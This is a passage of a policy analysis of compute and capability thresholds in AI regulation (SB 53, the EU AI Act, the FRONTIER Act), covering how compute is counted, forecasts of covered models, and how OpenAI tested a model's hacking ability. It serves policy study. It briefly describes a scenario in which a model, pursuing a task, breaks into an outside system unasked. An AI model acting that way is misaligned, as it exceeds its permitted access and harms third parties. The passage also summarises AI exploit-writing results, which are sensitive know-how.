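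Companies also make several versions of one model. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model, then 1.5 × 10^25 on a version for programming and the same again on a version for conversation. Under SB 53, each version would probably total 9.5 × 10^25, below the 10^26 threshold. The European Commission, by contrast, treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. With a tenth of the compute at each step, the EU total would probably be 1.1 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold of 10^25.

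The EU rules are less clear about whether training after release counts toward the total. The Act's recitals refer to work that improves a model "prior to deployment", which a company could read as excluding later updates. But the Commission expects providers to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life, which suggests that later updates count.

**Synthetic data.** Suppose a developer uses a large model with 400 billion active parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens, then trains a smaller model with 60 billion parameters on them. Generating text requires only the forward pass, at 2 operations per parameter for each token, so producing the data takes 8 × 10^24 operations. Training the smaller model takes another 3.6 × 10^24. The EU total for the smaller model is therefore 1.16 × 10^25, and its developer must notify the Commission. If the developer had put the text online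 publicly, the total would be only 3.6 × 10^24, although the model would be the same. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. That makes sense for a company that collects such text from the web without knowing its source, but not for one that generated the text itself.

**Failed runs.** The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through what researchers learn, such as an experiment that leads to a better training method. It doesn't mention crashes that force a company to restart the main run from an earlier saved copy. The lost work contributes nothing to the final model, so under the general rule it probably shouldn't count. A company that estimates compute from chip-hours might still count it unless it subtracts the lost time.

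**Number formats.** Computers can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and shorter formats are faster but less exact. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally at any precision, so a company that switches from 16 bits to 8 can reach the threshold in about half the time on the same chips. California's law counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid it by training with whole numbers. The EU Act counts only floating-point operations. The Commission's equal-counting rule might extend to integers, but it mentions only floating-point precision.

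### The figures and the reasons for them

Most compute thresholds in law are powers of ten, and legislators have given surprisingly little explanation for choosing one power rather than another.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the American pattern with a general threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Heim and Koessler, companies that trained a model above that threshold had to report how they protected its weights and share the results of tests in which people tried to make it misbehave. The order also required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed, whether or not their owners had trained anything on them. Two later California bills kept the 10^26 figure. According to a California Assembly analysis, the first, SB 1047, added a cost test of $100 million and a lower compute threshold for models fine-tuned from one it already covered. Governor Newsom vetoed SB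 1047 in September 2024 and signed the second bill, SB 53, a year later.

| Instrument | Figure | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None in the order for either figure; biological models can need much less compute |
| Commerce Department reporting proposal (2024, never finalised) | 10^26 | To carry out the executive order |
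| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 and a cost above $100 million; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | To cover only very expensive models and large modifications of them |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Compute is a relevant measure of high-impact capabilities |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Typical of a model with a billion parameters and a large training set |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | To cover the most advanced models and spare smaller companies |
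| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same figure as California's |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, set by decree | Same figure as the American laws |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | 10^26 | Same figure as the state laws |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | 10^25, according to David Sacks | Same figure as Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 |

The Commission has explained its 10^23 figure in the most detail. The Act's recitals suggest that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large training set should count as general-purpose. The Commission derived a compute figure from this description by examining eight models of about that size, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. Its consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to a comparison in *EU Commission* (2025) by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure tenfold because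 several of its earlier examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover.

Supporters of SB 53 defended its threshold of 10^26 operations by arguing, in a California Legislature bill analysis, that companies training at this scale spend hundreds of millions of dollars to do so. A rough calculation supports the order of magnitude. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100 hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. But the argument weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the price per operation halves, a company could reach the threshold by spending $70 million.

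The figure in Anthropic's draft bill has caused the most public disagreement. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology investor, attributed a threshold of 10^25 to the bill and warned that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The attribution is plausible because Anthropic (2026) proposed the same figure in its Advanced AI Framework in June, and a company spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA. However, the framework covers a developer only if it also meets a financial test, with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. If the draft keeps that second test, a startup could train well above 10^25 without being covered, and Sacks's warning would apply only to startups that had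 become very large businesses.

### How many models pass each line

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and 2 with more than 10^26, according to estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives these counts and forecasts their growth by the end of 2028.

Kumar and Manning start by forecasting how much computing the world will use for AI. Training compute in Epoch's database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a separate analysis of chip supply and data centres projected growth of 3.4-fold a year. They gave the second figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40% of this computing would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would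 go to research experiments, running models for users and other work.

Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of it, and the pattern was similar in earlier years. They assumed that this would continue and that the largest model of each year would use between 5% and 50% of the total. They drew random values for the uncertain quantities, added models to each size range until its share of compute was used up, and counted how many models exceeded each threshold.

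| Models | Count in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Released each year within a factor of ten of the largest run | Not given | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |

The medians imply that the number of models above a line at 10^26 will grow from 2 to about 80 in less than four years, with more models newly covered each year than the year before. An agency that hires only enough staff to read the first year's reports will soon have too few.

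These figures don't show how many companies will have to report. One developer may release several of the models, and some developers may offer theirs only in countries where neither the EU nor the American rules apply. Other biases make the forecast too low. Epoch's database includes only notable models, such as expensive or widely cited ones, and the forecast leaves out models that companies use internally without releasing, which SB 53 can also cover. The April 2025 counts are also 20 months old, a long time when total compute may be growing fourfold a year.

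### Who can check a developer's count

Anyone can estimate the training compute of an open model such as Llama from its published numbers of parameters and tokens. Developers of closed models usually publish neither, and there appear to be no public estimates of the compute used to train the closed frontier models of 2026. Outsiders can guess from the size of a company's data centres, how long training seems to have taken and how well the model performs, but the error in such a guess can easily be larger than the gap between the model's compute and the threshold.

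Even well-informed writers disagree about whether the public evidence shows any model meeting SB 53's threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model does, and places the threshold several orders of magnitude above the current generation. Epoch had already counted two models above the threshold, which is less than three times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

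SB 53 does little to settle such disagreements. A developer's transparency report must give details such as the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, but it need not give the training compute. If a company publishes no report for a powerful new model, an outsider can't tell whether the model is below the line or the company has ignored the law. In the EU, the Commission can check the calculation that a company sends with its notice, but the public does not see it, and a company that wrongly believes its model is below the line sends nothing.

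Heim and Koessler suggest that companies renting out computing power could verify a developer's compute count without learning its secrets. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can calculate the most operations the customer could have performed. If that maximum is below the threshold, the law clearly doesn't cover the customer. If it is above, the result is less helpful, because the provider may not know how much of the time was spent on training. If, as Kumar and Manning assume, only 40% of AI computing goes to training released models, rental records could overstate training compute by a factor of 2.5, even before any correction for utilisation. Google, Meta and xAI also run large data centres of their own, and no independent provider has records of the training done there.

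To check a developer's compute count, a regulator needs access to the developer's internal logs or an employee willing to report a false count. With utilisation records and a list of training runs, it could answer most questions within days, but it would ask for them only if it suspected that the company was near the threshold.

### Moving the line

A fixed threshold covers a changing set of models, and there are good arguments for moving it in either direction. Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which favours lowering the threshold. Cheaper computing brings smaller companies above it, which favours raising it. Evidence that the models just above the threshold pose little risk also favours raising it. Heim and Koessler add that the right threshold depends on conditions outside the laboratories, such as how many people want to misuse the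 models and how well institutions can cope with an attack. Whether compute predicts danger well enough to justify any threshold is a separate question.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warned California's working group that a threshold might come to cover too many models, too few, or both at once. It also predicted that legislators would leave out any method of updating the threshold unless somebody pushed for one. SB 53 does include a method, but it is weak. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but only the Legislature can change them, by passing another bill.

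The department must consider whether a company could tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer could verify the result. It must also align its recommendation with any federal definition, as long as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. If the FRONTIER Act became law with its present figure, the department would have a strong reason to keep California's figure unchanged.

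The EU can act faster. The Commission may change the 10^25 figure, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within a set period. The figure was unchanged in the Act as amended to July 2026. The 10^23 figure is even easier to change because it appears only in guidance, which the Commission can revise by itself. South Korea's government can change its figure by amending a decree, without a new act of parliament. An early version of SB 1047 would have allowed more flexibility than SB 53 by having a new state agency set the compute figure from 2027.

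Giving an agency this power saves the legislature from returning to the subject every year or two. It also brings back the risk of favouritism, since officials could move the threshold to include or exempt a particular company. Companies planning a year ahead would also have to guess where officials will set it.

A relative threshold would rise automatically as training runs grow. The law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If another company then trained a model with 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26. This would help a regulator, which could expect about 15 new models each year instead of a growing number, according to Kumar and Manning's forecast.

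But a developer can't tell whether the law covers its model without knowing how much compute its largest rival used, and rivals keep that figure secret. In this example, the law would also stop covering a model with 10^26 operations as soon as the larger one appeared, although the smaller model would be no less dangerous. A company could free its smaller competitors from reporting by training one enormous model.

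To address the secrecy problem, developers could report their totals confidentially, and the regulator could publish a fixed number each January for the year ahead, based on the largest run reported to it. Companies would then know the line before they planned their training. To stop older models from dropping out, the law could continue to cover any model that passed the line in force when its training began. The number of models under supervision would then grow by roughly 15 a year, still far more slowly than the number forecast to exceed a fixed line at 10^25.

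## Whether training compute tracks danger

Even a carefully counted compute threshold is useful only if the models above it tend to be more dangerous than the models below it. The argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. More training compute makes a model more capable.
2. A more capable model has more potential to cause severe harm.
3. A developer can know the compute before it releases the model.
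4. A compute threshold therefore finds the models worth examining.

Developers budget for compute before a training run starts, so the third premise is fairly secure. Most of the dispute is about the other two.

Heim and Koessler connect compute to danger in three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and the errors accumulate. If each correlation were 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and their errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. They accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

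They defend compute thresholds anyway, but only as an initial filter to identify which models companies and regulators should examine. Tests of those models should then determine which safeguards each one needs. A company might have to protect a model's weights as a precaution once the model passes the threshold, but it could relax that protection if tests found the model harmless. In general, they think that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties attached to it should be.

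Regulators in other fields also use simple thresholds to decide what needs closer scrutiny. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site in depth only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they average 45 million monthly users in the EU. A crude filter suits disclosure duties better than most other duties, because a company that has to report a harmless model bears only the cost of the paperwork.

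### How much compute buys

The link between compute and capability is strongest among models built in the same way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale of capability. The original GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They relate a model's score to its training compute by

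*S* = *k* ln *C* + *b*

where *S* is the capability score, *C* is again the training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. The number *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the training methods and data.

Ho and colleagues estimated *k* by comparing larger and smaller models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in a generation share a training recipe. The estimates averaged 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

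But *b* also rises as developers find better methods and data, and among the most capable models it rose by about 0.3 a year. Each year, a developer could therefore reach the same score with about a sixth of the compute needed the year before, since *e* raised to the power 0.297/0.168 is about 6. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of it may come from better data.

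Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year, based on a 2024 study. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. For each capability level, the paper draws a line through the models that had used the least compute so far to reach it. This gives a factor of 16 to 60 a year for 2023 to 2025, depending on how the lines are combined. Its forecast for the following year is about 20.

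| Source | Yearly fall in the compute needed for the same capability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No central figure | 2 to 6 times |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9 times | 3 to 40 times |
| Epoch AI newsletter essay | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |
| MIRI, forecast for the next year | 20 times | 2 to 200 times |

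The ranges are wide because companies keep their compute secret and tests soon become too easy to be useful for comparing new models with old ones. Ho and colleagues' result also depends heavily on which Llama generation they use to estimate *k*. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 a year, and Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20.

Even the lower estimates matter for a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year, one that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. If it falls sixfold each year, the same capability will take about 2.8 × 10^24.

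| Yearly fall | Compute in two years for what takes 10^26 today | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| 20 times | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

By most of these estimates, a developer that can just reach the American threshold today could therefore build a model as capable as today's while staying below the EU threshold within one to three years.

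The table assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute for small training runs as for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, added estimates from other research, and could explain less than a hundredfold gain at that size. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help large models more. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one.

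If that pattern holds, the table overstates how far the requirement will fall, because each new method saves less as the training run shrinks. Developers with the most compute would also gain the most from new methods. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 10^23 operations from experiments that used at most about 10^18, and the American threshold is a thousand times higher than 10^23.

One proposed remedy is to set the threshold in effective compute, which is a model's actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If efficiency triples each year, 10^25 operations in late 2028 would count as 9 × 10^25 operations of late 2026. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now, because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it. Under the estimates above, a company in late 2028 would pass a threshold of 10^26 in effective compute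 at 2.5 × 10^25 actual operations if efficiency had doubled each year, but at 2.5 × 10^21 if it had risen 200-fold each year.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

More compute also does not always mean more capability among models released within months of each other. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including programming. Each earlier GPT model was about a hundred times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue the trend.

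Epoch attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the stage that follows the long initial run called pre-training. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques then made it possible to train models to reason at length before answering, which Epoch estimates cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In Epoch's example, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Applying the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments than OpenAI had time for, with competitors close behind.

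Epoch expected the saving to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training after eight months, and further growth would raise the total substantially. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there appears to be no public estimate of its training compute, so outsiders cannot yet check the prediction.

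For now, training compute is a poor guide to the ability of the best-known models. Epoch AI publishes compute estimates alongside its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table compares four of these models. Kimi K2.5 is made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Capabilities Index | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
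|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No | No |

The last three models are too close to rank with confidence, yet xAI used about 86 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. The EU presumption covers GPT-4, by far the weakest of the four, but not Kimi K2.5. The Commission could correct this by designating Kimi K2.5.

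### Compute spent after training

A model also uses compute whenever it answers a question, and developers have found that models solve harder problems when they use more of this inference compute. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer takes about 10^16. A user can also run the model a thousand times on one problem and keep the best attempt. A model that is harmless with little inference compute can therefore be dangerous with more, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

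In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that nearly every major law on advanced AI assumes that larger pre-training runs are the main source of new capabilities. If inference also becomes an important source, the EU's threshold could miss the resulting gains unless officials read "training" very broadly. He also expects more companies to reach the frontier by different routes, which would make it harder for a regulator to find them by watching who buys the most chips.

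The EU and California count the compute used for the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the compute that customers buy once the model is in use.

Adding inference compute to the threshold would be difficult. A total across all users would mostly measure popularity, because a mediocre chatbot with 100 million users can use more compute than an excellent model serving one laboratory. The amount used on a single task is a better indicator of ability, but users choose that amount after release, when the developer's reporting duties should already have begun.

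A legislature could allow for later gains by setting the compute threshold lower. Heim and Koessler suggest a margin of about ten times the compute for post-training improvements, and doubt that such improvements would let a model skip several generations. If Epoch's tenfold estimate is right, the reasoning techniques alone would have used up that margin.

### From capability to severe harm

The second premise is plausible for general-purpose models. A model that writes better software can usually write better malware, and people rely more on a capable model, so its failures do more damage. But a general score can rise without a particular dangerous ability changing, and a model can have such an ability while scoring badly on everything else.

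Training compute may be an especially poor guide to the danger of specialised biological models. Heim and Koessler distinguish tools built for one task, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, from language models trained on a broad range of biological sequences, such as ESM3. The single-task tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of a general-purpose model, and the quality of their data matters much more. Researchers have little evidence that the tools' abilities grow predictably with compute. A threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many laboratories. The old executive order's separate biology threshold, 10^23 operations, had covered one model by July 2024, according to an estimate that Heim and Koessler cite. They are unsure whether any compute threshold makes sense for single-task tools, though one might for biological language models.

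In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue that a model's danger depends more on how and where it is used than on its training compute. They compare a large pickup truck driven slowly by experienced drivers with small cars driven at 90 miles an hour by teenagers. The small cars are more dangerous because of how people drive them. Similarly, a small model that helps make medical decisions may do more harm than a huge one that stays in a research laboratory. A model trained on medical records from North American hospitals could also give unreliable results in rural clinics in Africa, whatever its training compute.

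These harms are real, but frontier disclosure laws don't address most of them. Biased or unreliable medical software calls for rules on medical software, and Heim and Koessler agree that most AI rules should not depend on compute. Frazier and Reddie accept that a compute threshold may be a useful trigger for closer scrutiny. Their objection is strongest against a government that relies mainly on compute thresholds to regulate AI and neglects everything below them.

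How much harm a capability causes can also depend on conditions outside the laboratory. If software makers use AI to repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, the same hacking ability becomes less dangerous each year, but no measurement of the model would show the change.

### The critics

In a 2024 critique of compute thresholds, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds might quickly become obsolete, according to Heim and Koessler. They reply that she overlooks a threshold's limited role as a first filter, and that compute's relation to risk will probably weaken gradually. Most later estimates of algorithmic progress support Hooker's warning about obsolescence. If a legislature reviews its threshold every two or three years, equally capable models could need a tenth of the compute they needed at the last review.

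In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional in the spring of 2024, AI policy writer Dean Ball argued that a threshold gives companies one more reason to cut compute, which they already want to do because it is a cost. He contrasted this with American banking law, which imposes heavier rules on larger banks even though banks mostly want to grow anyway. To show how quickly efficiency improves, Ball cited a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about an eighteenth of the parameters.

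He concluded that both ways of managing a threshold fail. If the government raises the threshold along with the largest training runs, only the richest companies have duties, and smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities without having any duties. If it leaves the threshold at 10^26, cheaper computing eventually brings much of the industry under government supervision.

Ball's dilemma is a good argument against using one number to restrict every dangerous model. It is a weaker argument against disclosure, and he conceded that reporting requirements could remain for the largest training runs. He doubted that they would add much because the largest companies already test their models seriously, but outsiders cannot verify this without disclosure.

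### Whether a threshold catches the leaders

Supporters answer that a threshold only has to catch the first models with a new dangerous ability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a system in which companies test every model above a threshold set somewhat beyond the current generation. If the tests find nothing dangerous, the government raises the threshold for the next generation. Testing every new model instead would require thousands of expensive evaluations, mostly of models unlikely to be dangerous, and start-ups would struggle to pay for them.

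A compute threshold works only if the most capable models are above it. In 2025 they were above the European threshold, but many were probably below the American one of 10^26. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that most of the leading models released since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, or less than about 6 × 10^25. Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5, which was among the most capable models of its time, is 6.6 × 10^25. A developer that started there and increased its compute fivefold a year, the recent trend for the largest training runs, would have passed 10^26 in about three months. So the American threshold may well cover the leading models now, though it covered few of them when Newsom signed SB 53.

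Supporters can also argue that the leading developers still spend the most, so a measure based on scale will continue to identify them. Gundlach and colleagues' results support this argument, since new methods seem to benefit large developers more. A University of Chicago team's review in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also supports it, because it found that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

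But much of that spending goes to experiments, which the laws either exclude from a model's training compute or don't mention. According to Epoch's analysis of GPT-5, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though the company probably made its main model with a smaller training run. The leaders' heavy spending therefore supports counting a company's total research budget more than it supports counting the operations used to train one model.

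### How far behind the followers are

Some capable models will fall below any practical compute threshold. Supporters of a threshold can reply that these models come from developers who trail the leaders, and that a leading developer will already have disclosed the danger by the time the others catch up. Governments and software companies could then prepare for every model with the same dangerous ability, including those whose developers report nothing.

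The time available depends on how quickly followers catch up. The best evidence concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best of them were an average of three months behind the most capable models in October 2025, and an average of four months behind the best closed models by May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in computer hacking and defence at six to seven months in October 2026. The true gaps may be larger. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, although some of the private results may exaggerate it because outside companies ran the open models badly.

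Suppose a leading developer releases a model in January and reports that it can break into well-defended computer systems. On these figures, an open-weight model with similar skill would appear around July or August. Six months may be enough to repair the most important software, if the report is specific and reaches the people who maintain that software. Four months would be short for passing a law or building up stocks of a medicine. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so any preparation has to finish before the open-weight release.

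The warning also depends on a leading developer reaching the dangerous ability first. If a specialised company such as the imaginary Alder uses 6 × 10^24 operations to build the first dangerous hacking model, no leader will have disclosed the ability beforehand. The open-weight figures measure how long followers take to match the leaders, so they don't cover cases where a smaller developer gets there first.

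Even several months' warning may not be enough if defenders are slow to deliver fixes to users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The fixes were already public, and the attacks cost roughly $1,000 each. Earlier disclosure by a leading developer would have protected those users only if it had led Firefox's makers to deliver their fixes faster.

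## Capability cut-offs

Compute thresholds miss models like Alder's, which need little compute but are very good at one dangerous thing. A capability threshold targets the danger more directly, because the duty to report applies once a model can do something specified in advance, such as breaking into well-protected software. AI companies have set such thresholds for themselves since 2023. The EU has written one into law but still relies mainly on compute to apply it.

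### Ability, risk and harm

A capability threshold is easy to confuse with a risk threshold, which limits how likely a harm of a given size may be, and with a harm definition, which specifies the harms serious enough to count.

A model crosses a capability threshold for hacking as soon as testers show that it can, for example, break into a power company's network. Whether it also crosses a risk threshold depends on who can use it, how well its safeguards work and how quickly the power company repairs its software. If an attack then causes $300 million in damage and hurts nobody, the harm is too small to meet the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53.

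That definition, in CounselStack's copy of the statute, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text introduced in July, uses the same figures and requires the harm to come from a single incident. Ten separate attacks that each caused $200 million in damage would therefore not count. An attack that destroyed $200 million of property and reduced a company's market value by $5 billion would not count either, because the bill excludes losses in the value of equity.

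These definitions specify which dangers covered developers are to assess, but not which developers are covered. "Foreseeable and material" also gives no figure for how probable the harm must be. The House bill has a risk test elsewhere, under which licensed verification organisations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test has no numerical threshold either, so two organisations could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

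The bill also confuses risk thresholds with capability thresholds. It would require large developers to identify the "risk thresholds" they use to assess whether a model has a dangerous capability, but in practice these would mostly be capability thresholds.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, and capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safety measures. It favours capability thresholds because a model's capabilities are more directly related to danger than compute is, and easier to assess than risk. The paper argues that risk thresholds would be the best guide in principle, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for a strict rule, so companies should mainly use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds.

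Other industries use risk thresholds directly. Under US aviation rules, failures that prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. But AI has few incidents to learn from, unlike aviation, which has long accident records. The relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate.

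Even experienced regulators disagree about how much risk is acceptable. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, British rules on transporting dangerous substances allow up to a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels treat a one-in-a-billion chance as unacceptable.

The argument for estimating risk anyway is that capability thresholds set without such estimates may be much stricter for one danger than for another. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to disaster, and less often how likely that was. A company could then spend heavily on preventing an improbable biological attack while tolerating a far more probable cyberattack.

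### Four steps to a cut-off

A capability threshold depends on a threat scenario, an ability that would make the threat possible, a test used as a proxy for that ability, and a passing score. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a good example because the company has described some of the evidence it used. The threshold is part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in December 2023 that ties safeguards to levels of dangerous ability, including High and Critical.

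OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers two scenarios. In one, criminals without expert hackers use a model to attack a hospital through the web browser on its computers. In another, nobody intends harm, but the model breaks into an outside system while pursuing a task. Choosing a scenario requires judging whom to fear and what they could already do without the model. If skilled criminals could mount the same attack unaided, the model matters mainly because it lets less skilled people do so.

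A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, including the most severe kind, without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much human help is too much. If a person chose the browser to attack and restarted the model twice, the developer could reasonably argue either that this was too much help or that it wasn't.

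Nobody can try a model on every critical system, so testers choose examples. OpenAI first used ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that material from the benchmark might have been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. To test whether Astra could also find flaws, experts had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found new flaws and combined them into working attacks. Testers must then judge whether success on these few targets shows what the model could do to other software.

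OpenAI has not published a pass mark. It weighed the results together and concluded that Astra met the threshold. Outsiders could check a fixed mark more easily, but chance would affect the result. Suppose a model must solve 10 of the 20 flaws to count as Critical. If the tasks are independent, a model that solves such tasks 40% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of passing, and a model that solves them 60% of the time has about a one-in-eight chance of failing. Lowering the mark would miss fewer dangerous models but raise more false alarms.

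Koessler and colleagues' method offers a principled way to set the mark. Suppose a government will tolerate an increase of 1 in 1,000 in the yearly chance of a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. For small probabilities, the increase a model causes is roughly

*n* × *p* × *q*

where *n* is the number of groups that try to use the model for such an attack each year, *p* is the chance that it gives a group a working exploit the group couldn't otherwise get, and *q* is the chance that the exploit leads to damage on that scale. If *n* is 10 and *q* is 2%, *p* must stay below 0.5%. If safeguards block 95% of these attempts, the model itself could succeed up to 10% of the time. But if 100 groups try instead of 10, that figure falls to 1%.

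The capability threshold therefore changes tenfold depending on the guess about the number of criminals, and someone still has to translate *p* into a benchmark score. This is a strong reason to treat the calculation as a guide and not a rule. The calculation also shows why a company can release a model that has crossed a capability threshold, since better safeguards lower the risk even if the model's ability stays the same.

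### How developers have applied their own thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have often acted before they were sure that a model had crossed a threshold.

| Date | Model | Developer's finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
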